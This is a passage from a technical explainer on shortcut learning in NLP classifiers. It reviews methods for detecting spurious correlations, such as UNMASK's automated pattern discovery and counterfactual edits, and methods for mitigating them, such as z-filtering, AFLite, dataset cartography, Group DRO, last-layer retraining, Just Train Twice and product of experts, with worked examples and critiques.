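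Scores for single words also work poorly for shortcuts that are properties of the whole text, such as word overlap or the length of the hypothesis. No particular word is responsible for these, so the method has to divide the credit among many. Looking for patterns across many examples helps only to a degree. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) examined image classifiers with a tool that clusters the attribution maps of many images to reveal a model's different strategies. The tool struggled with complex features and with data in which exceptions to the shortcut were very rare, where a shortcut does the most harm.

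### Finding patterns automatically

All of these tests rely on people to guess the shortcut or write the examples. Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK procedure automates both steps and examines the data and the model separately.

The method begins with 5,000 training examples from MultiNLI, each a pair of sentences (a premise and a hypothesis), without their labels. The language model GPT-4o read these in batches of 40 and proposed up to five surface patterns per batch, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any pair. One pattern checks whether the sentences share more than two words, and another whether the hypothesis is over 1.5 times as long as the premise. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked that the code for the 625 proposed patterns matched their descriptions, and GPT-4o rewrote the faulty ones. Merging near-duplicates left 172 patterns.

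The researchers then ran every rule on 70% of the examples and used Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of seeing an association at least this strong if the pattern and the label were independent. They adjusted for the number of tests, so that false alarms should make up at most 5% of the patterns that pass, and required an odds ratio of at least 1.5. They retested the passing patterns on the other 30% of the examples. From those that passed again, they chose the final ten using a score that combines odds ratio, frequency and precision.

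GPT-4o doesn't see the labels, so it can't fit patterns to them. But its training data probably includes some of the many papers on negation and word overlap in NLI, so finding those two shortcuts is weaker evidence than finding shortcuts in an unstudied dataset would be.

The steps so far don't involve a trained classifier, and they also work on data meant for other purposes. Ravuru and Srivastava applied them to RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models, which score chatbot answers. The benchmark has six parts, and each prompt comes with a chosen and a rejected answer.

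| Part | Pattern in the answer | Goes with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.4 |
| Safety | Refusal of a request for personal information | Chosen | 161 |
| Math | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 |
| Factuality | Section headers | Chosen | 2.8 |
| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.0 |

None of the 95 candidates passed in the sixth part, which tests whether answers follow precise instructions. Ravuru and Srivastava present the list as a recovery of known biases in reward models, but they did not test any reward model on it, so the patterns show only what a reward model could exploit. Some may not be shortcuts, since refusing to give out personal information is presumably what makes an answer correct in a safety test.

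### Removing the pattern and watching the model

For MultiNLI, Ravuru and Srivastava then tested BERT and RoBERTa. They first looked at examples that contain a pattern but don't have the label associated with it, such as non-contradictions with a negation word. If a model predicts contradiction more often for these than for examples without the pattern, it may be using the pattern. All ten patterns passed this screening for both models. The screening is only preliminary, because the examples may differ in other ways too.

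In the main test, GPT-4o rewrites an example so that the rule no longer returns true but the relation between the sentences stays the same. Qwen3-32B then labels the new pair without knowing the old label. If the labels differ, or if the rule still returns true, GPT-4o tries again. For each accepted edit, the researchers measure how much the model's probability for the pattern's label *y* has changed:

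$$\Delta p = p(y \mid \text{edited}) - p(y \mid \text{original})$$

The edit doesn't change the correct label, so a model that ignores the pattern should show no systematic change. Ravuru and Srivastava count a pattern as exploited if the average falls by more than three percentage points and a paired *t*-test, which compares each example with its edited version, gives a *p*-value below 0.01. The table lists the ten patterns and the average change for BERT in percentage points.

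| Pattern | Predicts | Odds ratio | Change | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Over 50% of the shorter sentence's words shared | Entailment | 3.2 | −13.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Over 40% of all distinct words shared | Entailment | 3.1 | −11.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.3 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
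| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "Never", "nothing" or similar in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.6 | −8.6 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "is" or similar in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.4 | −6.7 | Yes | No |
| "All", "never" or similar in both, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.1 | −10.1 | Yes | No |
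| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 | No | No |

BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. Most of the patterns are versions of word overlap or negation, so the nine are not separate discoveries.

Nobody knows whether BERT uses the pattern in the last row, which has the highest odds ratio. Ravuru and Srivastava cite this row as proof that a strong correlation in the data need not matter to a model, but the change for BERT, −7.4 points, is about as large as for negation words in general. The pattern is rare, and only 27 usable edits were available, compared with 421 for negation. The researchers estimate that a test of that size would detect such an effect about a third of the time. With 78 edits, as many as for the "there" pattern, an equally strong effect would have given *t* = 2.8 and passed.

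The test depends heavily on the quality of the edits. The audit found that 94 of 100 edits preserved the correct label, but five of the six failures were among the 50 edits from MultiNLI, for example where "never" had become "rarely". Suppose 10% of edits turn a contradiction into a neutral pair. A perfect model would then lower its probability for contradiction from 1 to 0 in a tenth of the cases, an average change of −10 points, without using any shortcut. The five cases were borderline, so the true effect of these label changes is probably much smaller, but it is not negligible compared with changes of 7 to 15 points. It is somewhat reassuring that RoBERTa's predictions hardly changed on the same edits for three of the patterns, because they should have changed if many of the correct labels had.

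An edit can also satisfy the rule without removing the feature. In Ravuru and Srivastava's example, a hypothesis about temples in Nepal says that "neither" kind may take the pagoda form, and the edited version says that they "cannot". The rule for negation lists "can't" but not "cannot", so it counts the edited version as having no negation.

An edit can also remove several patterns at once. If a comment contains both a religious term and an insult, GPT-4o removes both, and the whole change is attributed to each. On CivilComments, all ten patterns passed for both models. The changes for BERT were between −24 and −67 points, which are upper limits on what each pattern contributes. In a stricter test that removed one pattern at a time, nine of the ten still passed for BERT.

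Some shortcuts can't be written as rules of this kind. Ravuru and Srivastava give the examples of topic, writing style and class imbalance, the last of which isn't a property of any single text.

### A null result on sentiment

As a control, Ravuru and Srivastava applied UNMASK to two sets of film reviews, IMDB and SST-2. The patterns it found were mostly lists of words like "terrible" and "excellent", with odds ratios of about 5 on average. Thirteen of the patterns had enough examples to test on BERT, and none counted as exploited. The average changes were −0.7 and −0.3 points. The researchers expected this because sentiment words express what the label records. They take this as a sign that the test correctly does not flag legitimate features.

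The result may reflect the edits more than the model. An edit that removes "terrible" must leave the review negative, so the review has to express the same opinion in other words. A crude model that only adds up positive and negative words, without understanding negation or irony, would still find negative words in the edited review and give nearly the same answer, so the test could not distinguish it from a model that understands the text.

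When the researchers erased the directions corresponding to these words from BERT's internal representation, accuracy on IMDB fell from 92% to 72%. The erasure removed more than individual words, but the drop shows that the model relied on the kind of information they carry. The paper also describes these words as correlations that models have learned to ignore, which can't be right given this result.

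The toxicity results make the explanation harder to accept. Insults such as "idiot" express toxicity much as "terrible" expresses a bad opinion, so by the same reasoning the test should have shown them to be legitimate. Instead, their effect was −67 points, the largest of any CivilComments pattern. The test seems to measure whether a model still recognizes the label when the usual words for it are absent. BERT does this for sentiment but not for toxicity, perhaps because there are many plain ways to call a film bad, while a toxic comment without an insult has to be subtler.

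The null result does show that the test doesn't flag every predictive word. A stronger control would plant a shortcut in the training data, as Du and colleagues did with a quotation mark, and check that UNMASK finds it and that the effect disappears when the planted feature no longer predicts the label.

### Does finding the shortcut help to remove it?

The rules can also sort the training data into groups without human labels. Ravuru and Srivastava used these groups to compare several debiasing methods, which a later section explains. The table gives overall accuracy on HANS and worst-group accuracy on CivilComments, as percentages averaged over three runs.

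| Method | HANS, BERT | HANS, RoBERTa | CivilComments, BERT | CivilComments, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 52.4 | 74.5 | 59.0 | 55.7 |
| Product of experts | 63.8 | 78.0 | 66.0 | 64.9 |
| Product of experts with group weights | 65.0 | 78.6 | 64.7 | 61.8 |
| Retraining the whole model on balanced groups | 56.8 | 76.7 | 67.0 | 71.8 |
| Retraining only the last layer on balanced groups | No gain | No gain | 71.8 | 72.1 |

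The ranking reverses between the tasks. Retraining the last layer was best on CivilComments, where it matched an earlier published result of 70.1% with hand-labeled groups, but it did not help on HANS. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that BERT's lower layers already separate toxic from harmless comments, so changing how the last layer weighs identity terms is enough. The NLI patterns are spread across three labels, and a new last layer may not be flexible enough to correct for them. They did not test this explanation, but the reversal appears with both models.

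It is less clear how much UNMASK's elaborate search contributes. Retraining BERT's last layer on CivilComments gave a worst-group accuracy of 71.8% with groups based on UNMASK's patterns and 68.2% with groups based on single words that had passed the same statistical tests. With product of experts, single words chosen by PMI did better (69.3%) than UNMASK (66.0%). Dropping the one pattern that had failed the stricter test raised worst-group accuracy from 70.7% to 71.8%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

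The diagnostics can also give conflicting results about whether a remedy has worked. On MultiNLI, retraining BERT's last layer made the average change after an edit 62% smaller, which would suggest that the model relies much less on shortcuts. But its HANS score did not improve, and its accuracy on the worst MultiNLI group fell from 62.1% to 37.9%. If a model becomes less confident in general, its output will change less after any edit, whatever features it relies on.

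## Can a dataset be balanced or filtered until no shortcut is left?

Equalizing class sizes doesn't remove a shortcut. The invented NLI dataset already has 500 contradictions and 500 other pairs, and negation still predicts the label. Class balancing can even make a shortcut more useful. Suppose a team starts with the same 500 other pairs but only 100 contradictions, of which 40 contain a negation word. The negation rule then labels 500 of the 600 pairs correctly, the same number as always answering "not a contradiction". If the team uses each contradiction five times to even out the classes, the counts match those of the original dataset, where the negation rule scores 66% and a constant answer 50%. The odds ratio is 7.7 before and after balancing, because multiplying the size of one class cancels out of the ratio.

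To remove the correlation, the team has to balance the groups:

| Version | Contradictions with / without negation | Others with / without negation | Total | Negation rule scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 / 300 | 40 / 460 | 1,000 | 66% |
| All groups cut to the smallest | 40 / 40 | 40 / 40 | 160 | 50% |
| Labels evened out by deleting pairs | 40 / 300 | 40 / 300 | 680 | 50% |
| Labels evened out by adding pairs | 200 / 460 | 200 / 460 | 1,320 | 50% |

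Making the groups equal in size discards 84% of the data. Balancing the labels separately for pairs with and without negation discards only 32%, but negation remains rare. The last version discards nothing, but someone has to write or generate 320 new pairs.

Standard methods for class imbalance use only an example's label or its difficulty. Henning and colleagues describe random oversampling, which duplicates examples of rare classes and can lead to overfitting, and random undersampling, which deletes examples of common classes and may discard useful ones. Oversampling has generally worked better in deep learning. Class weights have a similar effect, multiplying each example's loss by, for instance, the inverse frequency of its class. Focal loss replaces the usual loss −log *p*, where *p* is the probability of the correct label, with −(1 − *p*)^β log *p*. Suppose a model gives the correct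 label a probability of 0.95 where a shortcut works and 0.05 where it fails. With β = 2, focal loss divides the loss by 400 where the shortcut works and reduces it by only about a tenth where it fails. Focal loss can therefore give more relative weight to examples that break the shortcut, but it does the same for mislabeled examples. The survey reports gains of up to 20% from methods for class imbalance. It also warns that collecting more minority examples by keyword search can bias them, which is how the toxic comments in an earlier example acquired their shortcut.

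### Balancing many features at once

Real text has thousands of features that might predict a label. In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022) balance many of them together with a method called z-filtering. The features they use are single words, word pairs, the length of the hypothesis, its length relative to the premise, word overlap, and the prediction of a BERT model given only the hypothesis.

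Z-filtering builds a new dataset batch by batch. Before each batch, it computes the *z*-statistic of every feature in the dataset so far and lists the features most strongly tied to each label. It then rejects any new example that contains a feature on the list for its label. If 20 of the first 24 pairs with negation are contradictions, negation may be on the contradiction list. The filter then rejects further contradictions with negation but can still accept pairs with negation that have other labels, so the imbalance shrinks until negation is no longer on the list.

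To make up for the rejected examples, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, an early text-generating model, to write new NLI pairs. They trained it to give a hypothesis a lower probability when paired with the wrong label, and discarded pairs when RoBERTa-large gave their label a low probability. GPT-2's output still reproduced patterns from the annotators' writing, and z-filtering would have removed about 85% of its SNLI-style pairs, so they trained it further to avoid the features that would have led to their removal.

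The table shows BERT's accuracy in percent. The models in the first two columns were trained on versions of SNLI, and those in the other columns on versions of MultiNLI.

| Training data | SNLI | SNLI hard | MultiNLI | MultiNLI hard | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.5 | 80.3 | 84.1 | 75.9 | 54.4 |
| Original + filtered new pairs | 90.7 | 81.8 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 62.6 |
| Filtered original + filtered new pairs | 88.1 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 79.2 | 67.7 |

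Adding filtered pairs improved results on every test. Filtering the original data as well helped more on the difficult tests but lowered scores on the ordinary ones by 0.7 to 2.4 points. Gains on the "hard" tests are to be expected, because a hypothesis-only model selected their pairs and the filter also uses such a model's predictions. A broader set of seven adversarial tests is more informative, and average accuracy on it rose from 71.2% to 75.4%.

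Some of the improvement may not come from balance. The new MultiNLI versions are almost twice as large as the original, and BERT learns indirectly from RoBERTa-large, which checked the labels. That can't be the whole explanation, since RoBERTa-large itself gained 2.9 points on HANS. But the average gain shrank from 2.3 points for RoBERTa-base to 1.2 for RoBERTa-large. Replacing BERT with RoBERTa-large, without changing the data, raised the HANS score to 75.7%, higher than BERT scored with any of the filtered datasets.

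### Filtering without naming the shortcut

Z-filtering can only balance features that someone has listed. AFLite, which *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced for a dataset of commonsense puzzles, needs no list. It removes examples whose labels are too easy to predict. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied it to SNLI in these steps:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa-large on a random 10% of the data and set those examples aside.
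2. Use this model to turn every remaining pair into a vector of numbers.
3. Split the pairs at random many times. Each time, train a linear classifier on the vectors in one part and predict the labels in the other.
4. Give each pair a predictability score, the share of its predictions that were correct.
5. Delete the pairs with the highest scores, up to a fixed number and only above a threshold, then return to step 3.

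The procedure stops when too few pairs exceed the threshold or the dataset reaches its minimum size. In one run, 182,000 of SNLI's 550,000 pairs remained. The table shows how RoBERTa-large then performed on HANS pairs where the heuristic gives the wrong answer.

| Training data | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 550,000 pairs | 88.4 | 28.2 | 21.7 |
| 182,000 random pairs | 56.6 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
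| 182,000 pairs kept by AFLite | 94.1 | 46.3 | 38.5 |

Training on a third of the data worked better than training on all of it, although the constituent score varied greatly between runs (a standard deviation of 15 points). On two other collections of tests, covering linguistic phenomena and noisy input, scores with the filtered data were within three points above or below those with the full data. For images, training on filtered data worked much worse than training on the full dataset. A classifier trained on the 40% of ImageNet that AFLite kept scored 10.4% on a set of adversarial photos, compared with 8.5% for a random 40% and 20.6% for the full dataset.

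Le Bras and colleagues also filtered SNLI more strictly, down to 92,000 training pairs, and tested models on equally filtered data. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. The smaller training set explains little of this drop, since training on 92,000 randomly chosen pairs gave 88.3%. They conclude that ordinary benchmark scores overestimate what models can do.

The 30-point drop is a poor measure of that overestimate, because AFLite deletes examples that are easy for RoBERTa, whether or not a shortcut makes them easy. The vectors come from a model that has already learned something about the task, so a linear classifier can also use legitimate evidence in them. Human accuracy fell too, from 88.1% to 77.8%, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may remove genuinely easy examples. The filter also left some shortcuts in the data. A RoBERTa model given only the hypotheses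 still scored 48.5% after filtering (down from 72.0%), when guessing among three balanced labels would give 33%.

### Keeping the informative examples

Dataset cartography, from Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, sorts examples by how a model's predictions change during training. If $p_e$ is the probability of the correct label after pass *e* of *E* passes through the data, an example's confidence and variability are

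$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e, \qquad \hat{\sigma} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}(p_e - \hat{\mu})^2}$$

Suppose a model gives an example's correct label probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8 at three points in training. The example's confidence is the mean, 0.5, and its variability is the standard deviation, 0.29. This variability is high, so the example counts as ambiguous. An example with low variability is easy to learn if its confidence is high and hard to learn if its confidence is low. Hard-to-learn examples are often mislabeled. Exceptions to a shortcut could well be ambiguous, since a model that picks up the shortcut early will get them wrong before it gets them right.

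Swayamdipta and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on the most ambiguous third of SNLI. The model scored 92.2% on the ordinary test, compared with 92.0% after training on the full dataset, and 63.5% on an independent set of linguistic tests, compared with 61.8%. Training on a random third gave 91.3% and 60.4%. The linguistic tests don't target particular shortcuts, so the gain is only indirect evidence that the model relied on them less. Ambiguous examples alone may not be enough. On WinoGrande, training on less than the most ambiguous quarter of the data failed until the researchers mixed in some easy examples.

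More recent studies of data pruning, which shrinks datasets mainly to save computation, give less reason for optimism. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared selection methods on ten datasets with known shortcuts. One of its difficulty scores, EL2N, is the distance between a model's predicted probabilities and the correct answer. Selecting the hardest examples by EL2N usually weakened the shortcut's correlation with the label, but it improved worst-group accuracy only on several image datasets and on neither of the two text datasets. The table gives BERT's worst-group accuracy in percent after training on 40% of the data.

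| Examples kept | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 60.5 | 77.4 |
| Equal numbers from each group, where possible | 57.6 | 72.0 |
| Hardest | 46.0 | 63.0 |
| Mixed levels of difficulty | 65.6 | 51.7 |
| Medium difficulty | 61.8 | 63.9 |
| Easiest | 46.0 | 43.2 |

None of the EL2N-based selections beat random selection on both datasets. Balancing the groups also did worse than random selection, which is more surprising. For MultiNLI, this is probably because the groups weren't really balanced. A balanced subset with 40% of the training data would need almost 14,000 examples from each of the usual six groups, but the group of entailments with a negation word has only 1,521.

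Balancing the groups doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid shortcuts either. On two image datasets, Dharmasiri and colleagues compared small subsets with the same number of examples from each group. Worst-group accuracy was lower when the subsets contained the hardest examples in each group than when they contained easy or random examples. The hardest examples may include mislabeled or very unusual cases, which do more damage in a small dataset. *Data Pruning* (2026), a study that isn't about shortcuts, likewise found that selecting examples at random worked better than selecting them by difficulty score at the most extreme levels of pruning.

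A single difficulty score also mixes up two things. A photo of a waterbird can be hard because the bird is hard to recognize or because the background is land. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove for a simplified network that the shortcut dominates early losses if

$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$$

where β<sub>s</sub> and β<sub>c</sub> are the strengths of the shortcut and the core feature, and α is the share of examples that agree with the shortcut. At α = 0.9, the shortcut only has to be 1.25 times as strong as the core feature. Examples that agree with it then have low losses and the exceptions high ones, however clear their core features are.

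One remedy is to score the difficulty of each example's shortcut and core features separately. A first model is trained to rely on the shortcut by giving more weight to examples that are already easy for it. It is then frozen, and a second model is trained with its output added to the logarithm of the first model's probabilities, so that the second model lowers the loss most by learning what the first one missed. An example's accumulated loss in the first model measures the difficulty of its shortcut features, and its accumulated loss in the second measures the difficulty of its core features. A tenth of the Waterbirds training photos, selected with these scores, raised the worst-group accuracy of an ordinary model by 11.33 percentage points. It is an open question whether the separation works as well for text, where the core feature is often a relation between words.

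Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, argue that a model learns a shortcut mainly from a small number of the training examples that contain it, and they prune those examples. They note that earlier work mostly studied very common shortcuts, such as one present in 97% of a class, and that these are easier to detect in individual examples.

Pruning probably has to happen before training. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) took models that had learned a rare shortcut and trained them for another 70 passes without the examples responsible. The models relied on the shortcut about as much as before.

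### Too little balancing and too much

Could a better filter remove every shortcut? Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that it could not do so without also removing what the model needs to learn. Their argument starts from Gardner and colleagues' position that a word's correlation with a label is spurious because context can reverse its effect. Take a dataset of 100 restaurant reviews:

| Review | Label | Number |
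|---|---|---|
| The pizza was amazing | Positive | 25 |
| The pizza was awful | Negative | 25 |
| The pizza wasn't amazing | Negative | 25 |
| The pizza wasn't awful | Positive | 25 |

Every word occurs equally often with both labels, so no single word predicts the label. The verb and the adjective together determine it. A model can fit this data either by learning how negation works or by memorizing the four verb-adjective pairs.

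These pairs are also spurious by Gardner and colleagues' standard, because a longer context can reverse their meaning, as in "The pizza was amazing, if you like cardboard". Balancing single words is therefore not enough to remove every shortcut.

Suppose the team also balances the pairs by adding 25 sarcastic copies of each review with the opposite label. Each pair now has a positive label half the time, and no model can do better than 50% on these reviews. If the team could only delete reviews, it would have to delete all 100, because no pair occurs with both labels in the original data.

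In a longer review, a third word might reveal the sarcasm, but the same objection then applies to combinations of three words, and so on. If all combinations of up to *n* words are balanced, where *n* is the length of the longest text, every complete text is as likely to have one label as the other, so the dataset contains nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate level of balancing would remove all spurious correlations and keep enough signal, and whether an algorithm could find it.

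They expect filters like AFLite to move toward the extreme as the models behind them improve. Results on SNLI partly fit this expectation. When Le Bras and colleagues based the filter on BERT, a hypothesis-only RoBERTa scored 49.5% on the remaining data and people scored 80.3%. When they used the stronger RoBERTa as the filter, those scores fell to 48.5% and 77.8%. The stronger filter lowered human accuracy by 2.5 points, but lowered the accuracy of the hypothesis-only model, which relied on artifacts, by only 1.0 point.

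As further evidence, Schwartz and Stanovsky describe an arms race in which larger models soon solve each filtered dataset. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, accuracy rose from 47% to 93% within about two years. They attribute this to models finding subtler correlations, but accuracy would also rise if models were getting better at the task.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also think complete balancing would be undesirable even if it were possible. Texts leave much unsaid, and readers fill the gaps with default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive a gift. These assumptions are sometimes wrong, but a model without them would understand less. Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social biases, where developers have good reason to stop a model from using a default assumption.

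### What to do instead, and how far balancing can go

Schwartz and Stanovsky propose three alternatives to balancing. Dataset builders could collect more texts with negation, sarcasm, humor and metaphor, so that models learn how context changes meaning. Models could decline to answer, or ask for more information, when a text doesn't determine the label. Developers could use a few examples or none instead of training on large labeled datasets, which would expose the model to fewer annotation artifacts. They admit that a few examples can contain spurious correlations too, and that a model may already have learned others in pretraining.

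To illustrate the need for abstention, they gave a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought." A reader can't tell whether the writer liked the film, but the model labeled the sentence positive with 99.99% confidence. Even so, a model that abstains only when its confidence is low would still have answered, so developers would probably need to train it on undecidable examples.

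The proposal to add richer contexts is similar to balancing. Reviews containing "not amazing" teach a model about negation and also weaken the correlation between "amazing" and praise. But a builder who wants to cover negation can stop once there are enough examples for the model to learn it, without equalizing the counts for every word.

The impossibility argument is also narrower than the phrase "lost battle" in the title of Schwartz and Stanovsky's paper may suggest. It applies if every combination of words whose meaning context can reverse counts as spurious. Eisenstein treats a correlation as spurious only if changing the feature leaves the label unchanged, and under that definition there is much less to balance. If most of the positive reviews were about pizza and most of the negative ones about sushi, a team could even out the foods and leave "was amazing" and "wasn't amazing" alone.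 This would remove a shortcut without removing any information about sentiment, but someone would first have to identify food as irrelevant.

Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing can remove some spurious correlations and improve generalization. AFLite and z-filtering support this, since both improved results on HANS even though they left shortcuts behind. A team can't judge from label counts alone how much to balance or filter, because the subsets with weaker correlations in Dharmasiri and colleagues' study did not reliably produce better models. It has to train a model on each version of the data and test it on examples where the shortcut fails.

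## Does giving rare examples more weight during training help?

Balancing a dataset by deletion can discard most of it. A team can instead keep every example and give more weight to those where the shortcut fails. In the invented NLI dataset, the 40 non-contradictions with a negation word make up 4% of the pairs, so ERM gives them 4% of the weight. How a team can raise that share depends on whether it knows each example's group.

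### Training with group labels

With group labels, the simplest method divides each example's weight by the size of its group:

$$\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

Here *G* is the set of groups and $n_g$ is the number of examples in group *g*. Each of the four groups gets a quarter of the weight in the loss, and a pair from the smallest group counts 11.5 times as much as a pair from the largest. Resampling draws equally often from every group, which has the same effect on average. Subsampling cuts every group to the size of the smallest.

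Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2022) found in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that these methods did about as well as more elaborate ones. They also found that group labels matter more for choosing between trained models than for training them. Much of the benefit can therefore come from training models with many settings and keeping the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data.

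Reweighting and subsampling balance the loss equally well, but they can produce different models. A large model can memorize the 40 rare pairs, and once their loss is close to zero, multiplying it by a large weight changes little. In their 2020 experiments on model size, Sagawa and colleagues found that reweighting worked worse in larger models and that subsampling the majority worked better than reweighting. Subsampling removes many of the examples on which the shortcut lowers the loss.

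Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization), from Sagawa and colleagues' 2019 paper, does not fix the weights in advance. If $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss in group *g*, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_{q} \sum_{g} q_g L_g(\theta), \qquad q_g \ge 0, \quad \sum_g q_g = 1$$

The inner maximum would put all the weight on the group with the highest loss. To keep training stable, the algorithm shifts weight toward that group gradually. At each step, it multiplies each group's weight $q_g$ by $e^{\eta L_g}$, rescales the weights so that they sum to 1, and updates the model on the weighted loss.

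If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.05 in the smallest group and 0.95 in the other three, the losses are 3.00 and 0.05. With equal starting weights and η = 0.01, 100 updates at constant losses would raise the smallest group's weight from 25% to 86%. In practice, its loss would fall during training, and another group's loss might become the highest. Because the weights depend on difficulty rather than size, a large group can also end up with most of the weight.

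This only works while the groups' training losses differ. In Sagawa and colleagues' MultiNLI experiment, BERT fitted nearly all of the worst group's training examples, which left almost no loss for Group DRO to act on. The researchers therefore combined Group DRO with early stopping or a stronger penalty on large model weights, so that BERT could not fit every training example.

### Retraining only the last layer

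Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that an ordinary model often contains the core features already and that its last layer just relies too much on the others. Their method, deep feature reweighting, trains a model with ERM, freezes everything except the last layer, and fits a new last layer on held-out data with balanced groups. If *h* is the new layer and φ(*x*) is the frozen model's representation of a text, the objective is the group-weighted loss from above plus a penalty:

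$$\min_h \; \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g} \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(h(\phi(x_i)), y_i) + \gamma \lVert h \rVert^2$$

Training only BERT's last layer takes little compute, because for a task with two labels that layer has only about 1,500 of the model's more than 100 million weights.

The choice of data for the new layer seems to matter. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes a version that takes its balanced examples from the training set. Its worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was 58.0%, no better than the 58.6% of ERM. The model had already fitted those comments, so they may be poor evidence of which of its features work on new text. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the same version reached 90.2% on the bird photos of Waterbirds, compared with 62.6% for ERM.

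An experiment by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, suggests how much the last layer can matter. They trained image models on Waterbirds with two versions of a method that splits the training data into easier and harder halves and penalizes differences between them. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9% with one version and 69.0% with the other. Fitting new last layers on balanced validation data raised the scores to 90.3% and 90.6%, which nearly closed the gap between the two versions.

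A new last layer can't help if the layers below it haven't learned the right features, which may be another reason adding one didn't improve results on HANS in the UNMASK experiments.

### Training twice without group labels

Labeling every training example by group is expensive, and it requires someone to have named the shortcut. Just Train Twice, from Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), uses a first model's mistakes instead:

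1. Train a model with ERM, usually for a short time, so that it doesn't memorize the exceptions.
2. Collect the training examples that it gets wrong in an error set *E*.
3. Train a new model from the start, counting each example in *E* λ times.

The second model minimizes

$$\lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i)) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

The model from the first worked example compares the sentences correctly but answers "contradiction" whenever a negation word appears. Its error set is exactly the 40 non-contradictions with negation. With λ = 5, these examples count as 200, the same as the contradictions with negation, so a negation word no longer predicts the label.

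If the first model has learned only the negation rule, the outcome is worse. Its error set also contains the 300 contradictions without negation, which count as 1,500 against 460 other pairs without negation. In the reweighted data, 77% of the pairs without a negation word are contradictions, which creates a new shortcut in the opposite direction. The outcome therefore depends on how long the first model is trained and how large λ is. Developers usually choose both by checking worst-group accuracy on a validation set, so the method still needs some group labels.

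Mislabeled examples are another problem. Suppose 10% of the labels in the invented dataset are wrong, spread evenly over the four groups, and the first model again makes mistakes only on negation. The error set then has about 132 pairs, of which 36 are real exceptions to the shortcut and 96 are mislabeled. Most of the extra weight in the second model's training would go to the mislabeled pairs.

### Training alongside a biased model

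If developers know the shortcut but have no group labels, they can build a model that uses nothing else, such as a classifier that sees only the hypothesis. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, and He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, both train the main model together with such a bias-only model. This is the product of experts from earlier sections. If *p* is the main model's probability for a label and *b* is the bias-only model's, the combined probability is

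$$\hat{p}(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\, b(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)\, b(y' \mid x)}$$

Training lowers the loss of the combination but adjusts only the main model. The bias-only model stays fixed, and developers discard it afterward.

Suppose a task has two labels and a shortcut that is right in 90% of the examples. The bias-only model gives the shortcut's answer a probability of 0.9, while the untrained main model gives each label 0.5. The error signal is the amount of probability that training still has to move to the correct label.

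| | Bias-only model | Main model | Product | Error signal alone | Error signal in the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut is right (90%) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Shortcut is wrong (10%) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

In ordinary training, these examples start with a net pull of 0.40 toward the shortcut, as calculated in an earlier section. In the product, the pulls toward and away from the shortcut cancel, since 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. The pull toward a core feature that is always right is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. That is less than the 0.50 of ordinary training, but no net pull toward the shortcut competes with it, so the main model can learn the task without first learning the shortcut.

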